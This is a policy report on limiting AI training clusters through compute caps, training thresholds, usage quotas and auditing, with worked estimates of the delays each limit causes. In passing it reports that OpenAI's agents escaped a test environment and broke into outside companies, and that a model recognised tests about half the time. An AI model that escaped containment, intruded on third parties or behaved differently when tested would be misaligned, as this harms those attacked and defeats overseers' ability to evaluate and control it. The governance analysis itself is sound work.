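# Limiting AI training clusters: capping hardware, restricting its use, and enforcing the limits

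## What a training cluster is and why anyone would limit one

A training cluster is a large group of computer chips on which a company builds AI models. The chips are accelerators, processors designed for the arithmetic that AI needs, such as Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. Fast networking connects thousands of them so they can work on a single job. A limit on training clusters is a promise or rule that takes some of this hardware out of AI development. The developer switches off certain clusters, runs others only for named products, or accepts a cap on the capacity it may add. The aim is to slow the development of stronger models while letting people keep using existing ones.

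### Measuring the machines

Networking matters because the largest models do not fit on one chip. During training, each accelerator handles a share of the data or a slice of the model, and the accelerators must keep exchanging results. Chips in scattered buildings with slow links between them can run models that answer customers' questions, but they are poorly suited to a single large training run.

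Engineers state the size of a training run in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. They usually state a cluster's capacity in H100-equivalents, where one H100-equivalent is the speed of one Nvidia H100 chip. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts other chips to this unit by dividing their rated speed on 8-bit numbers by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations a second. Amazon's Trainium2 is about two thirds as fast as an H100 by this measure, so the roughly 700,000 Trainium2 chips at an Amazon campus in Indiana, which Anthropic uses, amount to about 470,000 H100-equivalents. Much training uses 16-bit numbers, though, and an H100 runs only half as fast on those, at about 10^15 operations a second. The calculations below use that lower figure.

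These are theoretical maximum speeds. A real job reaches only a fraction of them, called its utilisation, because chips wait for data and for each other.

### What the machines do all day

Four kinds of work compete for the same accelerators. In pretraining, a model learns to predict enormous quantities of text and other data. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as programming problems, a grader scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Researchers also run experiments, most of them far smaller than a full training run, to find out which ideas are worth more computing power. Inference means running a finished model, either for outside customers (external inference) or for the developer's own staff and their AI agents. These categories overlap, because reinforcement learning consists largely of a model producing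 outputs, which is also inference.

The most recent figures on how a leading developer divides its compute, or computing capacity, come from Anthropic's October 2026 filing for its stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware analysed the filing in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* and found that the company spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, with at most 27% going to serving paying customers and perhaps another 7% to free access to its model Claude. That leaves at least 66% for training, research and internal use. A year earlier, the share for paying customers had been as high as 44%. OpenAI divided its compute more evenly in 2025, with roughly half going to research and training and half to inference (running its models), according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026).

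So the split varies between companies and can shift a good deal within a year. Anthropic runs its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads", and where a developer works like that, no building is permanently the training cluster. A cluster that serves customers this month can train a model the next, and anyone who limits clusters has to account for that.

Inside the research half, the final training run, which produces the model a company releases, takes a small share of the spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and training compute in 2024 and only about a tenth of it on the final runs of released models. Their estimates for two smaller Chinese developers were 23% for MiniMax and 12% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data (training material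 that models generate) and models that were never released. These are shares of money, and the final runs' share of the arithmetic was probably somewhat higher, because experiments leave chips idle more often than a well-tuned final run does.

### Why the cluster, and not the run or the release

That small share is a good reason to look beyond the single training run. A cap on the FLOP that may go into any one model can miss growth in a developer's total compute. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* describes a case in which the final run took less compute than its predecessor's, but developing the model, experiments included, probably took more. OpenAI's capacity was growing fast, with spending on research compute heading from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025.

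Rules about releasing a model take effect even later. 80,000 Hours (2026), a nonprofit that publishes research and podcasts on careers and global problems, calls such rules checkpoints. A company may keep building until a model shows some dangerous ability, and must then prove that it can control the model before going further. By then the model exists, and someone can steal it. The proof also depends on tests, and models increasingly detect when they are being tested. About half the time, OpenAI's model Astra could tell that it was in a test. Enforcing a limit on clusters requires knowing what the machines are doing, which is hard, but it doesn't require evaluating any model.

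The drawback of limiting a cluster is that it is blunt. Idling a cluster stops all the work on it, including safety research, whether or not the models were dangerous. A checkpoint, by contrast, delays a company only for as long as its problem lasts, and a company with no problem loses almost nothing.

### From the 2023 letter to the calls of 2026

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter that drew more than 31,000 signatures. It called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be "public and verifiable", and governments were to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not agree. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) explained that research in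 general, and products already on the market, could continue. No leading developer adopted the pause. The letter based its limit on how powerful a model was and did not specify how to check compliance. It also quoted an earlier statement in which OpenAI foresaw a time when the most advanced developers should limit how fast the compute used for new models grows.

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposed a worldwide "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent dangerous training runs by restricting access to computing hardware, which it described as largely unregulated.

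The politics changed in the summer of 2026. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and broken into at least two outside companies. A week later, over 1,100 employees of AI companies released a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which eventually had 1,386 signatories. Pacing means deliberately slowing the most capable models without stopping all AI work. The signatories believed that AI might soon automate AI research, and that its abilities could then grow faster than anyone could understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing. They did not ask any company to slow down at that moment, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

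OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement. Its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, but most staff did not sign. According to a count reproduced in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace* (2026), about 10% of Anthropic's employees, 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's signed.

The statement proposes no mechanism and doesn't mention clusters. Proposals that do include a mechanism soon bring clusters up. In July, the nonprofit AI Futures Project argued for delaying superintelligence to 2040, as Axios reported in *First look* (2026). In August, it published *How to pace the US frontier*. The simplest option in that paper is a temporary, mandatory pause on improving the leading models, including unreleased ones. One way to enforce the pause would be to make companies use all their compute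 for inference, which would restrict every cluster they have.

In early September, the lead lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged developers to pace frontier development together, in a letter on the New York State Assembly (2026) website. On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that within nine hours the four biggest laboratories supported a slower pace. Amodei has since proposed legislation. He had seen little sense in slowing down in 2023 because, he argued, the models of that time could not yet act coherently on their own or carry out serious cyberattacks, according to Business Standard's *From AI race to AI brakes*.

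### The case for and the case against

Stronger models need a lot of hardware, and hardware is easier to count than ideas. Automated research would need it too, because a developer's AI researchers are copies of a model, and the number that can work at once depends on the chips available for them. Limiting chips would therefore limit the acceleration that the July signatories feared. This would gain time, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches what he calls critical levels could substantially reduce the risk, if developers spend it on making models reliable. Developers are unlikely to slow down alone, because whoever does so first loses customers and researchers to the rest. *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, 2026) described the situation in those terms, and the standard solution is a limit that binds everyone and that outsiders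 can check. Such a limit need not leave compute idle. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposed that pacing should move it from the riskiest internal research to customers and safety work.

One objection to limiting compute is that capability also depends on how efficiently developers use it. 80,000 Hours compares a compute ceiling to a limit on a car's fuel, which holds until somebody builds a more efficient engine. In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek matched the best American models with reportedly a fraction of the compute. A developer under a limit could also seek machines elsewhere, since Epoch AI estimated in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that the five best-equipped developers together used probably less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Limits could also help rivals who have not agreed to them. American companies and officials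 fear handing the lead to China, where critics call the push for limits a "Cold War tactic", according to TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'*. Slowing down also costs money and delays benefits such as new medicines. Anthropic owes Amazon at least $110 billion and Google at least $114.5 billion over the coming years, whether or not it uses the machines.

The strength of these objections depends on the limit. Efficiency gains undermine a fixed ceiling meant to last ten years more than a one-year pause, though finding them takes experiments, which also need compute. The worry about rivals is most serious when one company acts alone. Spare capacity elsewhere in the world is a problem for any limit that covers only a list of named clusters, however many companies sign it.

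### The parts of an arrangement, and an example

An arrangement to limit clusters starts with a list that gives each cluster's location, chips, capacity and status. Idle clusters do no work for a stated period, restricted clusters run only named products or kinds of work, and the rest are unrestricted. The list must name the permitted products for restricted clusters, because allowing "inference" in general would also allow the developer's own research agents. An outside auditor checks that the clusters are used as the list specifies. In AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, inspectors would identify the jobs that use the most compute, check whether they are research into stronger models, and monitor how much capacity goes to internal inference. The arrangement also sets penalties for a breach and either an end date or a condition that ends the limit.

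The following developer is invented, and so are all its numbers. It has 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, of which it uses 500,000 for research and training and 500,000 to serve customers. It makes this pledge:

| Cluster | H100-equivalents | Status under the pledge |
|---|---:|---|
| North (newest chips) | 400,000 | Idle for 12 months |
| South | 250,000 | Restricted to existing chat and coding products |
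| East (older, mixed chips) | 150,000 | Restricted to existing chat and coding products |
| Rented capacity | 100,000 | Free |
| Capacity abroad | 100,000 | Free |

The size is realistic, though modest by now. Epoch AI's central estimates for the end of 2025 range from 615,000 H100-equivalents for SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to 1.74 million for OpenAI. Anthropic (1.19 million) and Meta's AI laboratory (just under a million) were close to the invented figure. North would be a little smaller than the Indiana campus. The example is simplified in one way: this developer owns most of its machines, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs.

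To see what the developer gives up with North, multiply its capacity by the speed of an H100, by the utilisation and by the number of seconds in a year. At 40% utilisation:

400,000 × 10^15 FLOP per second × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 seconds ≈ 5 × 10^27 FLOP

Forty per cent is on the high side. Denain and Wu assumed 15 to 35% in pretraining for the Chinese developers, whose chips exchange data more slowly than H100s do. That range would give North between 1.9 and 4.4 × 10^27 FLOP. They assumed 5 to 20% in reinforcement learning, which would give even less. The result is also what North could do in a year, and how much it would have done without the pledge depends on how the developer divided it between research and customers.

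The pledge leaves 200,000 H100-equivalents for research, a cut of 60%. The products used 500,000 before, and South and East together supply only 400,000, so this figure assumes that customers accept less. If the developer makes up the missing 100,000 from its free machines, research keeps 100,000, a cut of 80%.

The pledge has no auditor and no penalty. It also has no compute cap, so the developer may buy or rent as much new capacity as it likes. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2024 and again in 2025. At that rate, the invented developer would replace all of North's compute in less than five months.

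## Choosing what to limit and where to set the limit

The hypothetical developer's pledge applies to clusters, but a limit can instead apply to the total capacity a developer uses, the size of any one cluster, the number of operations in a training run, the share of compute that goes to each use, or the electricity used. The choice determines how much research the developer can still do, who can check compliance, and how the developer could build stronger models without breaking the rule, since every option leaves some way to do so.

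### Limits on hardware

A compute cap covers all the capacity a developer owns, rents or otherwise uses. It restrains growth but doesn't affect how the developer divides its machines, so a company at its cap can still move capacity from serving customers to training. To check a cap, an auditor would compare the company's inventory and rental contracts with the sales records of chipmakers and cloud companies. Outsiders can do part of this work by tracing who owns the chips, although the owner often isn't the user. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them.

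The cap has to count speed, because a developer limited to a number of chips would swap its old ones for faster ones. A chip's speed depends on the format of the numbers it works on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), therefore multiplies the speed by the length of those numbers in bits. An H100 performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 990 × 16 = 15,840. It scores practically the same on 8-bit numbers, which it processes about twice as fast, so a developer gains nothing by declaring one format instead of the other.

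A cap on the size of any one cluster targets the largest training runs. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include a similar limit, set on processing speed. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would prohibit speeds above 10^19 FLOP per second, or about 10,000 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* would prohibit speeds above 10^20, or about 100,000 H100s. Both would require licenses starting at a hundredth of the prohibited speed. Clusters of 10,000 or more H100s are fairly easy to see from outside because they draw about 10 megawatts or more and need bulky cooling equipment.

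The obvious way to evade a size ceiling is to build several clusters just below it and connect them. This works poorly for pretraining but better for reinforcement learning, where separate machines can generate a model's attempts at a task and send back only the results. A size ceiling therefore needs a definition of "one cluster". MIRI's draft counts chips together if they share a location, are networked to work on the same job, or sit in machines whose links add up to more than 25 gigabits a second.

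Naming sites has a precedent in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, in which the naval powers listed by name the existing warships they would scrap and also limited the displacement, or weight, of future ships. The invented pledge has only a list. The advantage of a list is that whoever draws it up can pick the machines that matter most for training, and almost anyone can tell whether a large building is drawing power. A cap of 600,000 H100-equivalents would remove exactly as much capacity as idling North, but the developer could meet it by giving up South and East and keeping North, its newest and best-connected cluster. The list prevents this, although the developer could still move North's chips to an unlisted building unless the list also identifies the chips.

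Power is the easiest quantity to measure, since the utility already meters it. The hypothetical developer uses roughly a gigawatt, at about one kilowatt per H100. A power limit would restrain expansion for a while, but newer chips do more arithmetic per watt, so a developer could stay under the limit for years while its compute grew. A meter also can't show what the chips are doing, or even that they are AI chips, since aluminium smelters and cryptocurrency mines draw large, steady loads too. Power is more useful as a check on some other limit, for instance to confirm that a cluster reported as idle is not running.

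### Limits on the training run

Existing laws mostly set thresholds for the computation used to train a single model. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP in total, and its developer then has additional obligations. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 required developers to report models above 10^26 FLOP, until President Trump revoked it. Exceeding these thresholds triggers duties but is not prohibited, so a developer that fulfils the duties may train any number of models, each with any amount of computation.

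The figures also come from the developers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) examined the arrangements in the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom and found no independent technical means of checking them in any of the three. It also noted that the thresholds stay fixed while the training compute of leading models doubles about every six months, or tenfold in 20 months. A threshold that only a few companies could reach when it was set soon covers many more. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, made this objection in October 2026 to a draft bill that he attributed to Anthropic. The bill would treat models above 10^25 FLOP as frontier systems, and Sacks expected it to cover most of Silicon Valley eventually, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point about the number, since 10,000 rented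 H100s at 40% utilisation reach 10^25 FLOP in about a month.

MIRI's draft shows what a training threshold looks like when it really is a limit. The United States and China would lead a coalition of countries that apply these rules:

| What the rule covers | Amount | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Any training run | Up to 10^22 FLOP | No approval needed |
| Any training run | Above 10^22 FLOP | Approval in advance, and monitoring |
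| Any training run | Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model | Above 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Cluster of chips | Above 16 H100-equivalents | Only in declared and monitored facilities |

The cluster rule is meant to make the training rules enforceable. It does not cap cluster size, so a data centre with 400,000 chips would remain legal. The size of a training run is computing speed multiplied by time, so someone with only a few chips would need a very long time to complete a forbidden run. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, using 8-bit numbers at 50% utilisation, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Sixteen H100s cost around $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any hobbyist would cross the cluster threshold by accident.

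The drafters also tried to anticipate attempts to undercount training compute. They count FLOP either as 16-bit equivalents or as the operations the chips performed, whichever is higher. A large search over training settings counts as training if it changes a model's parameters (its internal numbers). All further training of a model that predates the agreement is subject to the lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP. This matters because many strong models are already public, and nobody can recall them.

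MIRI's draft, published in November 2025, would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, a level developers had already exceeded. Between 50 and 100 models had passed it by the middle of that year, and DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the best of its time, took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. MIRI set the limit low partly because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous, and partly because training keeps getting more efficient. Historically, the FLOP needed to reach a given level of ability has fallen about threefold a year. At that rate, 10^24 FLOP would achieve in about two years what takes 10^25 now. The draft would therefore also prohibit much of the research that makes training more efficient. MIRI admits that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but without the restriction, developers could soon train more capable models within the limit.

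A more basic gap in training thresholds is that they don't count inference compute, the compute used to run a model. A developer can use more of it to make a finished model more capable, by letting the model reason for longer or by having it try a problem many times and keeping the best answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) gives the illustration of an ability that would take 10^26 FLOP of training if the model answered in one pass, but might take only 10^24 if the model made up the difference with inference compute. It also lists three other ways to stay under a threshold, which researchers had identified earlier: fine-tuning an already trained smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and enlarging an existing model.

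The laws do not cover inference. MIRI's draft depends on stopping before anyone trains a model that is dangerous to run, and its drafters accept that governments would otherwise have to control inference as well. *The Closing Window* (2026), which builds on MIRI's proposal, adds that inspectors would need to monitor even small clusters if those clusters could run catastrophically dangerous models.

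### Limits on what the compute is for

A rule about shares of compute leaves the machines on but restricts what they are used for. The AI Futures Project has proposed the most detailed version, which the US government would impose on American developers. During a temporary pause, it would require 100% external inference, so any compute not serving outside customers must stand idle. No developer could then train a new model, but staff could keep finding ways to run existing models more efficiently. A developer could also prepare by generating large amounts of training data before the rule took effect.

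The longer-lasting version would reserve at least 70% of compute for external inference and at least 25% for safety research that the company publishes or for outside safety organisations. That would leave at most 5% for everything else, including research into stronger models.

The publication requirement exists because safety and capabilities research overlap, and a regulator who knows less than the company will struggle to separate them. A company that must publish its code and results has little reason to use this compute for capabilities, since it would pay for the work and its competitors would share the benefit. But it might also keep its best methods out of safety experiments to avoid giving them away, which would make the experiments less useful. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with a floor of about 5%, allow auditors to approve some redactions, and raise the floor once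 the arrangement seemed to work.

The quota for external inference has its own loopholes. An outside company could buy access to the model, use it to produce training data and sell the data back to the developer. Or the developer could train on the records of its customers' conversations. The proposal would forbid both. It would be harder to stop a developer from filling the quota by giving away inference that there is little demand for, though this would be expensive.

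Only someone inside the company can check shares, because a chip serving a customer looks much the same from outside as one serving the company's own research agents, so the proposal relies on auditors with the access of a privileged employee. Another weakness is that a fixed share grows with the company's total compute, so five per cent may be a small amount this year and a large one in two years. The AI Futures Project would have the government measure capabilities and adjust the floors. It also concedes that keeping the percentage constant would gain most of the extra time while models are still relatively weak, although the time would be worth more later.

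### Limits that wait for danger, or leave the hardware alone

The Institute for Progress would not restrict anything yet. In its version of pacing, the government and developers would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks and set a threshold for each. If a company crossed one, incentives would shift compute and researchers from that work to serving customers, new applications, safety research or society's defences. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would draw up guidelines containing the thresholds and a plan for making this shift.

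A conditional limit gives up very little if the danger never arrives, which is one of the five criteria the institute sets for any policy of this kind. It may also be easier to agree on, because someone who doubts that automated research will speed up dramatically can accept a threshold they never expect anyone to reach. But it leaves most of the decisions for later. The institute gives no numbers for the thresholds, and crossing one would only trigger "consideration" of moving resources. The institute also expects that an acceleration could come quickly and with little warning, which would leave little time to decide. A threshold determines only when to act, and somebody still has to decide how much compute to move and how to count it, so a conditional limit needs one of the other quantities ready in advance.

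Some proposals restrict which models researchers may use rather than the number of machines. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable" but wants speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors. One possible limit, reported in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026), is a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help develop the next. The AI Futures Project offers a stricter version, in which AI research could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier, as an alternative to its floors. It estimates from its modelling that this rule would slow progress less than the floors at low levels of capability and more at high ones. An auditor would have to judge which uses of a model count as AI research,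 and the developer could still run as many copies of the older model as its chips allow.

*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a bill by Sanders and Casar in the US Congress, goes much further. It would ban superintelligence outright and pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules. The sponsors' summary defines superintelligence by what a system can do and gives no quantity of hardware, so officials would probably have to choose one to enforce the pause.

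### One developer under three limits

Suppose that the invented developer, with its 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, accepts one of three limits in place of its pledge: a compute cap at its present size, a ban on training runs above 10^27 FLOP (the figure in both *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*), or the pair of floors, 70% and 25%. Suppose also that its total compute quadruples in a year, as OpenAI's did in 2025, wherever the limit allows. The table gives the most compute, in H100-equivalents, that the developer could use for research into stronger models if it dropped every customer it was allowed to drop.

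| Limit | On the first day | After a year |
|---|---:|---:|
| The original pledge (named clusters) | 200,000 | 3,200,000 |
| Compute cap of 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| No run above 10^27 FLOP | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |
| 70% external inference, 25% published safety research | 50,000 | 200,000 |

The cap does not reduce the developer's computing capacity on the first day. Research keeps its 500,000 H100-equivalents if the developer keeps its customers and their demand doesn't grow, but shrinks if they want more. After a year, the cap matters more than anything in the pledge, because it has blocked 3,000,000 H100-equivalents of new capacity that the pledge would have allowed.

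The ban on large runs barely reduces the total amount of research. At 40% utilisation North performs 1.6 × 10^20 FLOP a second, so it reaches 10^27 FLOP after 72 days and could complete five runs of the maximum size in a year. The developer loses the chance to spend North's whole year on one model five times as large. That could be a real loss, but most research compute goes to experiments, which could continue. A lower threshold would restrict the developer much more. North passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP in about 17 hours and MIRI's 10^24 in an hour and three quarters. A ban at 10^24 would end the developer's work on large new models, though North could still complete about 5,000 runs of the permitted size each year. This is another reason MIRI wants to require approval for the smaller runs and ban some research.

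The floors cut research by 90%, from 500,000 H100-equivalents to 50,000. The real fall is probably smaller, since the AI Futures Project assumes that the published safety work would advance capabilities about as much as another 5% of compute would. The developer must also find customers for 700,000 H100-equivalents, when it now uses 500,000 to serve them. If demand doesn't rise and idle machines don't count towards the floor, it can run only about 714,000 in total, including 36,000 for research. If its compute grows fourfold a year, the 5% left for research will reach 500,000 again after about 20 months. Adding the compute cap would keep it at 50,000.

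### Which limit suits a pledge, a law or a treaty

For a private pledge, limiting named clusters has the most advantages. A company can switch off its own building without waiting for a law, and competitors can see that it has done so. A compute cap would complement this well, though outsiders would find it harder to check. Private promises about training runs are weak because only the company sees the logs. Anthropic, for instance, has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to work on security and alignment. The delay may well be worthwhile, but it leaves the machines free for other research in the meantime. Limits set as shares are credible only if the company lets auditors in. That is more plausible than it was, since Amodei says Anthropic has begun working with embedded outside evaluators.

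A government can compel access and punish lies, which makes shares by use much more practical in domestic law. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews with staff and protection for whistleblowers might suffice to verify the shares if penalties were harsh enough. Companies keep earning money from their machines, and setting the same percentage for all of them gives officials less room to punish a company they dislike than judging risk case by case would. A law with floors should probably include a cap too, for the reason the example shows. Training thresholds are still useful for deciding which developers a law covers, although a threshold on total capacity would better address Sacks's worry about start-ups. The conditional approach also fits domestic law best, because it needs an authority that can measure the danger and then move resources quickly.

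Rival states need limits that each can verify the other is keeping, which favours limits on physical things. Limits on shares and training runs require inspectors inside the data centres. MIRI's draft would have American and Chinese inspectors present to approve every run above 10^22 FLOP. The AI Futures Project expects that, without preparation, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a time, because nobody could yet verify subtler limits.

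A treaty also particularly needs a limit on total capacity, because chips that pile up during a pause shorten the breakout time, the interval between a decision to cheat and useful results. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause between a leader and a follower in which compute keeps growing. In one worked example, cooperation holds only until month 18.9, because after that a secret project would catch up too fast for the other side to respond. MIRI's draft would let the coalition limit annual AI chip production for much the same reason.

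How low a treaty can set its limit depends on what the parties can detect. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that data centres of 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody is hiding them, and that detection gets much harder below that size. They can't rule out that a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000. MIRI's limit of 16 H100-equivalents is hundreds of times lower than what satellites can detect, so enforcing it would depend on sales records, domestic police work and informants.

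## Estimating how much a limit slows a developer, and what rivals gain

A developer that loses 60% of its research chips loses much less than 60% of its progress. So far, each step in what models can do has required multiplying their compute, so the effect of a cut depends on the ratio of the old amount to the new. Falling from 1,000,000 chips to 500,000 reduces ability about as much as falling from 100,000 to 50,000. If the remaining compute then grows at the old rate, the developer keeps improving but stays some months behind where it would have been.

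Growth rates alone give a rough estimate of how many months a limit delays a developer. Suppose a developer's compute grows fourfold a year, as OpenAI's has, while better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability to a third each year. Together these are equivalent to a twelvefold increase in compute each year, or about 3.6 doublings. Halving the developer's compute then delays it by a little over three months. If methods improve tenfold a year, which the Institute for Progress considers possible, the delay is only a little over two months, because the developer makes up for the lost compute sooner.

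### Turning compute into months

The Institute for Progress got a similar figure by comparing countries. The leading American developers have roughly 16 times as much compute as the Chinese ones, even counting the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad. Based on how capabilities have risen with compute in the past, the institute estimated that this advantage alone should give the Americans a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Sixteen is four doublings, so each halving of compute would set a developer back about 3.25 months. The actual lead is about half the estimated 13 months, and the institute attributes the difference to Chinese companies copying American models.

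The estimate of 3.25 months per halving is towards the low end, since other conversions give longer delays. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years, which implies a delay of 3.6 to 7.2 months per halving. The institute's own August 2026 report pairs a tenfold advantage with a lead of about eight months, and cites an industry estimate that stopping the copying would add about seven more. The combined lead of about 15 months implies 4.5 months per halving.

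Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) approached the question in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* using the time horizon, a measure devised by the research nonprofit METR. A model's time horizon is the length, in human working time, of the tasks it completes half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, while compute also grew exponentially.

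Their theory has two parts. A model's time horizon depends on A × C, where C is the compute used to train it and A is the efficiency of the training methods. Efficiency in turn improves at a speed that depends on E, the compute spent on experiments:

speed of improvement in A ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here λ measures how much extra experiments help, and β how much harder new ideas become to find as methods improve. If E grows steadily, the growth rate of A settles at λ/β times the growth rate of E. Both compute and time horizons did grow steadily over those six years, and in this theory that can happen only if a given percentage of extra training compute always lengthens the time horizon by the same percentage. It follows that

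growth rate of time horizon = c × growth rate of research compute

where c is a constant. Halve the growth rate of compute, and time horizons grow half as fast.

To test the theory, Whitfill and his coauthors compared models built with the same methods but different amounts of compute, using the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families. The theory predicts that time horizon plotted against compute, both on logarithmic scales, forms a straight line with the same slope for every family. A single slope accounted for 91% of the variation across 30 data points, and for 95% after they corrected for models trained on more or less data than is ideal for their size. They don't treat the result as decisive, because the line flattened somewhat at the top and they tested only two families.

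The slope was 0.454, which means that halving the training compute shortens the time horizon by about 27%. If time horizons double every seven months, the developer needs 3.2 months to make up that loss. The Institute for Progress reached a very similar figure, 3.25 months, from a quite different comparison. But both figures rest on the trends of recent years, and time horizons have since grown faster. Mozilla, the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser, estimated that the time horizons of closed models (the ones whose developers do not let others download them) now double every 5.5 months, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. At that speed, the developer would make up the same 27% loss in 2.5 months.

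### The invented developer's delay

Under its pledge, the invented developer's research compute falls from 500,000 H100-equivalents to 200,000. That is a factor of 2.5, or 1.32 halvings, and at 3.25 months each the cost is about 4.3 months. The other limits from the previous section work the same way:

| Limit | Research compute with the limit | Without it | Halvings | Delay in months |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
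| Pledge, customers accept less | 200,000 | 500,000 | 1.3 | 4.3 |
| Pledge, customers keep all they had | 100,000 | 500,000 | 2.3 | 7.5 |
| 5% of compute left for research | 50,000 | 500,000 | 3.3 | 10.8 |
| Compute cap, after one year | 500,000 | 2,000,000 | 2.0 | 6.5 |

The last row is for a case in which half the compute goes to research and total compute would otherwise have quadrupled. With Astral Codex Ten's range, the figure in the first row would be 4.8 to 9.5 months instead of 4.3.

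When North shuts down, the developer keeps the capabilities of its existing models. The delay builds up as new models arrive later, or weaker, than they otherwise would have. Because final training runs take only a small share of research compute, the developer could keep its next run at full size and cut experiments instead, which would mainly delay or weaken the models after that.

Unlike the other limits, the cap stops growth, so the delay it causes lengthens each month it lasts, whereas a single cut delays a developer by a fixed number of months. Whitfill and his coauthors took OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028, and estimated when models would complete month-long tasks half the time. They got 2033, against 2029 if compute kept to its old trend. For 80% reliability, the delay was seven years. Harder milestones slip further because more of the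 progress towards them has to happen in the slow period. When they allowed for the flattening in their data, the delay for week-long tasks grew from two years to seven. The specific years are now out of date, given how quickly time horizons have grown since, but the pattern would hold for any limit that slows growth for years.

### What the estimate leaves out

The simple conversion assumes that a limit doesn't slow the discovery of new methods. But a developer with fewer chips also runs fewer experiments, so its methods should improve more slowly. In the theory of Whitfill and his coauthors, if a developer's research compute falls once and then grows at its old rate, the developer eventually falls behind its former path by as long as its compute takes to return to its level before the cut. If compute quadruples every year, recovering from a 2.5-fold cut takes about eight months, nearly twice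 the 4.3 months in the table. The 4.3-month figure suits a limit on one developer among many, because that developer can still pick up ideas from the others. The eight-month figure is more plausible when a law limits every developer, because the whole field then runs fewer experiments. A 12-month limit would probably end before the full eight-month delay had built up.

A limit on chips leaves human researchers in place, but their work offsets little of the slowdown. When Whitfill and his coauthors added human researchers to their equations, with staff growing as OpenAI's had, halving compute growth reduced the growth of time horizons by about 45% instead of 50%.

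AI systems that do research are a bigger complication. The theory rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI systems improve AI at an accelerating rate without more hardware. If this is possible, a developer under a cap could keep speeding up, and the estimates above would overstate the delay. But idling a cluster stops the AI researchers running on it as well as the experiments, which could lengthen the delay. Which effect is larger depends on whether research is limited more by ideas or by the hardware to test them, and there is little evidence on that yet.

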